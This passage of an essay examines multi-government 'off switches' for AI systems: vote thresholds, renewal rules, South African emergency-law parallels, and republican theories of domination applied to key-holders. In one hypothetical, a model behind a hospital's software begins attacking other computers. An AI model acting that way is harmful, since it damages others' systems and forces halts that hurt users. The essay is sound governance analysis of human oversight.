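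Sharing information also has limits. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the information can be dangerous to spread, and that people often still disagree after a full briefing. For example, the five governments might all need to see a test showing that a model can design a weapon, but the results might be too dangerous for any of them to send to the others.

Shared interests have a different effect, because they fix some votes in advance while the written rule stays the same. Suppose two of the five governments have large AI companies at home and will never vote to halt. A 3-of-5 rule then needs all three of the others, and the chance of a needed halt falls from 94.2% to 51.2%. If instead two governments have fallen behind and will always vote to halt, one more vote is enough, and the chance of a wrongful halt rises from 0.86% to 27%.

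The second case is worse if one of those governments has unlocked chips, since it could vote for a halt it wouldn't have to obey. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a country wants to vote on a climate project but will go ahead whatever the result. They think letting that country influence a decision that binds only the others might be unfair, and that excluding it might encourage countries to defer to votes. For an off switch, that would mean giving keys only to governments whose own systems the switch can stop. It is a good rule, though excluding a country with many unlocked chips would give it one less reason to join.

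### A different number for each step

A halt of three days does much less damage than a halt of three years, so it need not require as much consent. Any two of the five holders above might be able to order a three-day halt, while extending it would take three. The two-holder rule would produce a halt in 99.3% of real dangers and 8.1% of false alarms. That rate of wrongful halts is tolerable if they really last only three days and the hospitals have a backup.

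If the holders use those days to gather new evidence and judge afresh, only about one false alarm in 1,400 leads to a longer halt. If they repeat their first opinions, about one in 117 does, the same as for a single 3-of-5 vote. Much of the benefit of a second vote therefore depends on someone learning something new between the votes.

South Africa's constitution uses steps of this kind for states of emergency. Under section 37, as given by Acts Online, a declaration lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and every later one needs at least 60%. The Assembly must first hold a public debate, according to ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights*. In an Assembly of 400, the thresholds are 201 votes and then 240, so the number of members who can end the emergency by withholding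 support falls from 200 to 161.

The emergency powers lapse, and get harder to renew the longer they last. That makes sense when a government might want to keep them. It fits a long AI halt less well, because a dangerous model doesn't become safer after 21 days. Suppose a halt is needed for ten years and must be renewed every three months by three of the five holders. If each vote were independent and had a 94.2% chance of being right, the halt would have only about a 9% chance of surviving all forty votes. Real votes wouldn't be fully independent, but elections would replace some of the holders, and the pressure to restart would grow.

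It might be better to let short halts lapse automatically, and to let a long halt continue until enough holders vote to resume. The threshold for resuming then becomes the important one. On the same invented figures, requiring three votes to resume would allow a dangerous restart 5.8% of the time, and requiring four would cut this to 0.67%. But with four required, a safe system would get the votes to restart 91.9% of the time instead of 99.1%. Any two holders could also keep everyone's AI switched off, which two governments that had fallen behind would have a strong incentive to do.

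The number of holders who must agree could also depend on how drastic the measure is. Under the American bill, an order might begin by limiting access or disabling a single capability, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. One official would decide on every step. A shared system could instead let two holders slow a model down but require three to shut it off.

Steps also create new ways to cheat. If any two holders can order a three-day halt, they can renew it every three days for as long as they like. The rules would have to make renewal harder, perhaps by requiring a third holder or new evidence.

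South Africa's experience points to another way around a required vote. When Covid arrived in March 2020, a minister declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute, the Disaster Management Act. This let her close schools, restrict movement and ban the sale of hot cooked food. A state of disaster lapses after three months, but the minister can extend it by a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly. The Democratic Alliance, then in opposition, argued that this created something like a state of emergency without the votes that section 37 requires. A divided Constitutional Court dismissed the party's case in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026).

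The government had a real argument. Following an earlier case, the High Court had reasoned that section 37 requires special votes because a state of emergency permits departures from the constitution, while a state of disaster doesn't. Courts and parliamentary committees could also still check the minister. But this distinction may have mattered little to people confined to their homes.

The party had asked the courts to let the Assembly vote to cancel the minister's measures. That check would have been weaker than the one in section 37, because the measures would have continued unless the Assembly acted. If its members had split evenly, a state of emergency would have ended after 21 days, but a state of disaster would have continued.

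An AI agreement could have the same gap. Five governments might negotiate thresholds for short halts, long halts and restarts, while the US Commerce Department kept the export powers it used against Anthropic in June 2026. The department could then stop an American company's model with one letter, without the other four governments' agreement.

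## Whether shared control ends domination

Suppose that no government keeps a power of this kind outside the agreement, so that the five really do hold the only means of halting AI, and that a halt takes three signatures. The argument that this ends arbitrary power has three steps:

1. A key-holder's power over the users of AI is arbitrary if it can halt their systems and they do not control how it uses that ability.
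2. Under halt by command, with a threshold of two or more, no key-holder can halt anything alone.
3. So no single key-holder has arbitrary power over the users, which means that no single key-holder dominates them.

Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* illustrates control with the example of a woman who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad. She gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When she asks for it one Friday, he refuses. He stops her from travelling but doesn't dominate her, because he is following terms she set. A laboratory that gave outsiders the keys to its own models, on terms it wrote and could revise, would be in her position. Most people subject to a worldwide off switch would not be, because nobody would have asked them about the terms.

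The conclusion that no single holder dominates the users leaves open whether several holders do so together. Three governments, for example, might jointly dominate a laboratory that none of them could dominate alone.

Whether the second step holds also depends on the rule. Under halt by lapse with unanimous renewal, each holder has the power of a sole master, because it can halt the laboratory by refusing to renew. Even under halt by command, the step can become false partway through a decision. Once two of the five governments have signed an order, any of the other three can complete it alone, so the laboratory is at the mercy of each of them for as long as those two signatures stand.

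### Three masters

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) uses a case much like this against Pettit's whole theory. Three masters share a slave. None is strong enough to coerce him alone, but any two are. One master is cruel and eager to coerce him, while the other two are kind and refuse to help. The slave then depends on each of the kind masters, since either could change their mind and join the cruel one. Oddly, the cruel master does not dominate him, because she cannot coerce him while the others refuse.

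Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated if all three masters are kind, even though no single change of heart could hurt him. The slave still has reason to flatter his masters, and Pettit thinks that people who need to flatter the powerful are not free. The slave is also protected only by his masters' goodwill, and the point of Pettit's theory is that goodwill is not enough. Simpson calls this *polyadic domination*, in which several people have an uncontrolled power over someone that they can use only by acting together.

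Simpson argues that people can jointly hold a power that none of them holds individually. If a president, a defence minister and a chief of staff must turn their keys at exactly the same moment to launch a nuclear weapon, the three together have the power to launch it, though none of them has it alone. Simpson uses this example to answer the objection that there are no joint powers, only the separate powers of individuals.

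Simpson then argues that Pettit can't reject joint powers without undermining his own theory. In that theory, the state protects individuals from each other, and the people protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it together. If the people have this joint power, they could also use it against any individual, and if they don't, the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense either way, and that freedom has to rest partly on other people's civic virtue. The character of an off switch's key-holders would then matter a good deal. Kinder holders would still have the power to halt the AI, but on Simpson's view some reliance on their kindness is unavoidable.

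### The jogger's neighbours

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept most of Simpson's steps but deny that people have a joint power whenever they could conceivably gang up. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Suppose that two of them would even like to. They still can't do it until they meet two further conditions:

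- *Awareness*: each must know that the other wants to attack, and know that the other knows it.
- *Strategy*: both must have an obvious plan in mind, such as a time and place to meet.

In a healthy society, strangers rarely meet either condition. A would-be mugger can't easily ask around for a partner, because most people would be horrified and might call the police. The neighbours are therefore only a *potential* team. They become a *capable* team when all they lack is a shared wish to attack, and an *actual* team when they join forces. Lovett and Pettit say that capable teams dominate people but potential teams do not.

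The white customers of a café in the early twentieth-century American South are an example of a capable team. Everyone there knew that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would back him up, so they dominated that customer even when nobody told him to leave.

The same distinction answers the claim about the people as a whole. Citizens with a tradition of protest can be capable of resisting a government that abuses the constitution, since each knows that others will join in. They needn't be capable of joining together to attack a random individual, because anyone who proposed it would probably meet resistance from the norms and civic groups that make protest possible.

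The reply is weaker when there are only a few masters, who could quickly find out each other's wishes and make a plan. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might sensibly fear them, but say he would be fearing domination that may soon begin rather than domination that already exists. That distinction would probably matter little to the slave, but the line between possible and actual domination has to be drawn somewhere. In *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, Carter (2019) argues against a related theory that if merely possible constraints count, however improbable, then unfreedom is everywhere. Lovett and Pettit seem right about the jogger, at least.

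### Key-holders already have a plan

Their reply does not help the five governments, though. Key-holders know who the others are, can ask them whether they want a halt, and have a standard order that takes effect once enough of them have signed. They therefore meet the awareness and strategy conditions as soon as the switch is ready. They have to, because an off switch would be useless in an emergency if its holders couldn't find each other or agree on a procedure.

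By Lovett and Pettit's own test, any three of the five governments are a capable team. There are ten such groups, and a laboratory is subject to all of them even if no single government dominates it.

The five governments may even form a single agent. Lovett and Pettit count corporations and states as agents because they have settled ways of forming judgements and acting on them, and a council of key-holders with permanent staff and regular meetings would have such ways too. Pettit's *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024) uses a similar idea to defend divided government. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes had mocked divided government as a body with several heads, because they thought every state needs one sovereign. Pettit replies that the sovereign can be the whole system of courts, legislature and voters working under common rules. Bodin made the same mistake as a visitor who tours every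 Oxford college and then asks to see the university, which the colleges together make up. This is a good defence of divided government, but it also suggests that five governments operating one switch under common rules can be one master.

Before the switch existed, the five governments that hold its keys might have been only a potential coalition against a laboratory in a sixth country, because they would have had to agree on sanctions or harsher measures and then carry them out. The switch gives them a joint power they may not have had before. Dividing the keys reduces domination compared with letting one government hold the switch, but it may increase domination compared with having no switch.

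Whether to build a switch is still an open question. Republicans accept that a state needs coercive power to stop private people from dominating each other, and a company with an AI system that nobody else could restrain might dominate many people. But those who accept a switch for this reason need to say who controls it, just as republicans ask who controls the state.

Perhaps key-holders could be like the citizens in Lovett and Pettit's democracy, able to act together against a dangerous system but not against a business rival. That would only work if a government proposing a selfish halt ran a serious risk of exposure. The rules could require every proposal to cite evidence and to be published even if it failed. But the lock only counts signatures, whatever the motives behind them, and three governments could privately agree on their story before any of them filed a proposal. Banning such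 talks would also make it harder to act on a real alarm, especially one that was dangerous to publicise.

### People without keys

If the United States and China both hold keys, each will try to protect its own laboratories from the other. Neither has much reason to protect a hospital in Nairobi that relies on an American AI model. The two governments may check each other effectively without giving the hospital any control over either.

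Pettit's praise of divided power has never depended only on officials checking officials. His account of the Roman republic includes the ten tribunes, to whom ordinary citizens could appeal against an official's action. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit says that the people must control the authorities and also the framework under which the authorities work. For the framework, he suggests referendums that citizens can start themselves. For the authorities, he describes three kinds of control, each of which has a rough equivalent for an off switch:

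- *Disciplinary* controls make officials follow rules and give reasons. A treaty could require the key-holders to state which systems a halt covers and on what evidence.
- *Contestatory* controls let people challenge a decision in court, in the press or in the street. The Nairobi hospital could have a right to ask an independent tribunal for an exemption.
- *Selectional* controls let people choose officials or influence how others choose them. Voters in a democratic key-holder have this already, but the hospital's patients do not.

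Such controls can work without anyone using them, because officials who expect a challenge may behave better. But they have to be secure. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), especially its chapter *Democratic control*, Pettit says that people control a government only if their influence on it is individualised, unconditioned and effective, and pushes it in a direction they can accept. The "unconditioned" requirement is the hardest to meet for an off switch. If the five governments set up a tribunal for the hospital and can vote to abolish it, the hospital's influence lasts only as long as they allow it. The key-holders therefore must not have sole power to change the rules.

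On Pettit's view, a country can be dominated under the treaty even if it joined voluntarily. He gives a traditional example: a foreigner who wanted to live in ancient Rome could agree to become a slave, and he was no less a slave for having agreed. The right to leave isn't much help either if a country has filled its data centres with chips that only the key-holders can license. Many other countries would never have joined, though their hospitals might depend on models running in countries that did.

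At the other extreme, the treaty could give everybody a key. Pettit dismisses a universal veto over state action as clearly infeasible, and a switch with eight billion vetoes would never work. He asks instead for an equal share of control. In his view, someone who insists on more than an equal share is trying to dominate the others. By that standard, so is a great power that wants a permanent veto. But an equal share can be tiny, and Simpson, like several other critics, doubts that one vote among millions gives anybody control.

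Under Pettit's test, control is strong enough if people can regard an unwelcome decision as just tough luck. A family whose house loses value because of a new road will be unhappy, but it needn't feel dominated if the planners followed fair rules and had to take its interests into account. The test is not impossibly demanding, according to a lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025), and it leaves officials some discretion.

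Suppose the hospital's diagnostic software stops because the model behind it has begun to attack other computers. The key-holders publish their evidence, stop their own copies and hear the hospital's request for an exemption. The hospital's managers could reasonably call that bad luck. If three governments instead stopped the model to help their own companies, which sell a competing product, the managers would have good reason to be angry, even though the lock would have checked the same number of valid signatures. Even the first halt does harm. *Domination and Enforcement*, a later paper that takes up Simpson's challenge, describes justified state enforcement as an unfortunate fact.

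### The holder who won't sign

If all five governments must sign, whether to halt AI or to keep it running, each can charge for its signature. A government that does this might say it isn't interfering with anybody, and it could use a distinction that Lovett and Pettit make. An employee may defer to the person with the deciding vote on her pay rise, but not because he can interfere in her choices. Could withholding a signature be like withholding a pay rise?

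Under halt by lapse, where AI systems must stop unless their authorization is renewed, a government that withholds its signature takes away a laboratory's option to run its models, just as it would by ordering a halt. Under halt by command, where systems run until they are ordered to stop, a veto is easier to defend against the charge of domination, because a government that blocks a halt leaves everyone's systems running. But people who fear those systems then depend on that government's goodwill for their protection. As Simpson reads Pettit, freedom requires that nobody else can decide at will whether to protect you.

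A company can also make use of a holdout. Pettit thinks lobbyists do well in the US Congress partly because they may need to win over only a few legislators, sometimes just one, to block a policy. In Australia, where the governing party normally votes together, they have to persuade a whole party or a senior minister. He calls this comparison tentative and uses it to argue for dividing power moderately. Like a lobbyist in Congress, an AI company trying to block a halt would need to win over only one government under a 5-of-5 rule, but it would need three under a 3-of-5 rule.

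Another remedy is to restrict how holders argue. Pettit contrasts a committee whose members bargain as hard as they like with one whose members must give reasons that count from everyone's point of view. In the second, a member who can only say that a proposal benefits his own side risks ridicule. That risk may restrain members of a planning committee, but Russia publicly vetoed a resolution against its own invasion, so embarrassment can't be relied on to move a government with something important at stake. A threshold that lets the others proceed without the holdout is more dependable.

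The same problem arises when somebody has to lift a halt. A key-holder that refuses to end a halt is exercising power even though it only leaves things as they are, just as the friend who kept the passport was when he refused to return it. The friend's refusal was acceptable because he and the woman had agreed on the terms in advance. If key-holders have not agreed what evidence would justify restarting a system, each of them can keep inventing new conditions.

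Suppose that halting AI requires three of five governments and lifting the halt requires all five. No government can halt AI alone, but once a halt is in place, any one of them can keep it there by refusing to lift it. The three-step argument therefore holds only until the first halt. For it to hold afterward, lifting a halt must require no more than four of the five governments, so that no single government can prevent a restart.

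### Three sets of key-holders

How much domination remains depends on who the holders are and what they can do together. The three arrangements below all use halt by command.

| Arrangement | Can one holder cause a halt? | Can one holder prevent a halt? | Who has some control over the holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five allied governments, any three of which can halt or restart | No | No | Their own citizens |
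| Two rival powers, both of which must agree to a halt | No | Yes, either | Their own citizens, as far as each government allows |
| The same five governments, plus a citizens' panel that must also agree to a halt | No | No government can, but the panel can | Their own citizens, plus a small sample of everyone else |

The five allies do best on the three-step argument, since none of them can halt AI, block a halt or prevent a restart alone. But they are also the group most able to act together, because they share intelligence, their officials already know each other, and they may have similar views about which foreign laboratories are dangerous. A Chinese laboratory would probably see them as a single master. It would still be somewhat better off than under the American government alone, because it could look for three governments willing to block a halt.

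One of the allies may also be at a disadvantage. The website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summarises Pettit's worry about a "sticky minority", a group that the majority consistently outvotes. If four of the allies favour frequent halts and the fifth does not, the fifth's vote never changes the outcome. An equal vote also does little to protect a member if the others turn on it. Simpson compares this to a gang attacking one of its own members, who lacks control over what happens even if he has had an equal say in everything the gang does.

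When two rivals must both agree to a halt, each is very well protected from the other. Neither China nor the United States can halt the other's AI without its consent. But together they could agree to stop everyone else's advanced AI and continue with their own. This would take a remarkable improvement in relations, and probability matters to Lovett and Pettit, who want protections that make interference as unlikely as possible. They also insist, however, that people need protection in case the powerful change their minds, and Brazil would have none if the United States and China made a deal.

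No threshold can fix an arrangement in which two rival powers hold the only keys. If a halt requires k of n holders to agree, k must be at least 2 to prevent any one holder from causing a halt alone, and at most n − 1 to prevent any one holder from blocking it. With two holders, k would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, so meeting both conditions takes at least three holders. If both powers had to sign and the dangerous system belonged to one of them, that power could refuse.

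A panel chosen by lot would give a vote to people no government had picked. There are loose ancient precedents. Athens chose many officials by lot, and Pettit mentions Roman courts of up to a hundred citizens that heard challenges to magistrates' sanctions. If a halt needed the agreement of three of the five governments and a majority of a hundred people drawn at random from the whole world, about four of the hundred would be American, so Washington would probably be reluctant to accept the arrangement.

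The governments would find the panel harder to co-opt. They would not know its members in advance, so they could not spend years doing them favours, and the members would go home afterwards and live with the result. But everyone else would have very little control over the panel. Each person would have roughly a one in 80 million chance of a seat on any given panel, and no way to choose or dismiss its members. The members would probably also learn about the danger from government briefings. If the governments could dissolve a panel that annoyed them, it would keep its veto only as long as they allowed it to.

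Fifty panel members could block a halt by refusing, but that seems a poor use of them in an emergency because they might need days to understand the evidence. The panel would be more useful as a court of appeal. The governments could start a short halt themselves, and the panel could hear from the Nairobi hospital before anyone extended the halt, which would give the hospital something closer to a tribune.

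### Halts that bind their authors

Another way to restrain the holders is to make every halt apply to them too. The all-or-nothing signatures in Buterin's scheme do this. Rousseau thought something similar made majority rule acceptable. He wanted citizens to vote only on general laws, where personal and factional interests would influence them less.

If a halt mechanism cannot stop one laboratory without stopping others, the key-holders cannot single out a critic or a commercial rival, even if they want to. Pettit counts outside checks that remove an option as protection against domination, so on his theory this mechanism is less dominating than one that can stop a single laboratory.

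The remaining power to halt everybody could still be arbitrary. If the people affected have no influence over when the holders use it, they are still subject to someone else's will, even though the holders will suffer too. A general rule can also be unfair. Suppose the United States has just finished training the world's best model and persuades two allies to halt all further training. American laboratories would have to stop too, but the United States would stay ahead for as long as the halt lasted.

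Pettit makes a related objection to Rousseau. Even when a law applies to everyone, a defeated minority will often have good reason to suspect that the majority voted for its own interests. China would suspect the same of a halt here. The halt would be easier for China to accept if it also limited the use of the new American model, because the United States would give up some of its lead and have a reason to want the halt to end. But a government that expects to lose that much may refuse to sign even when the danger is real.
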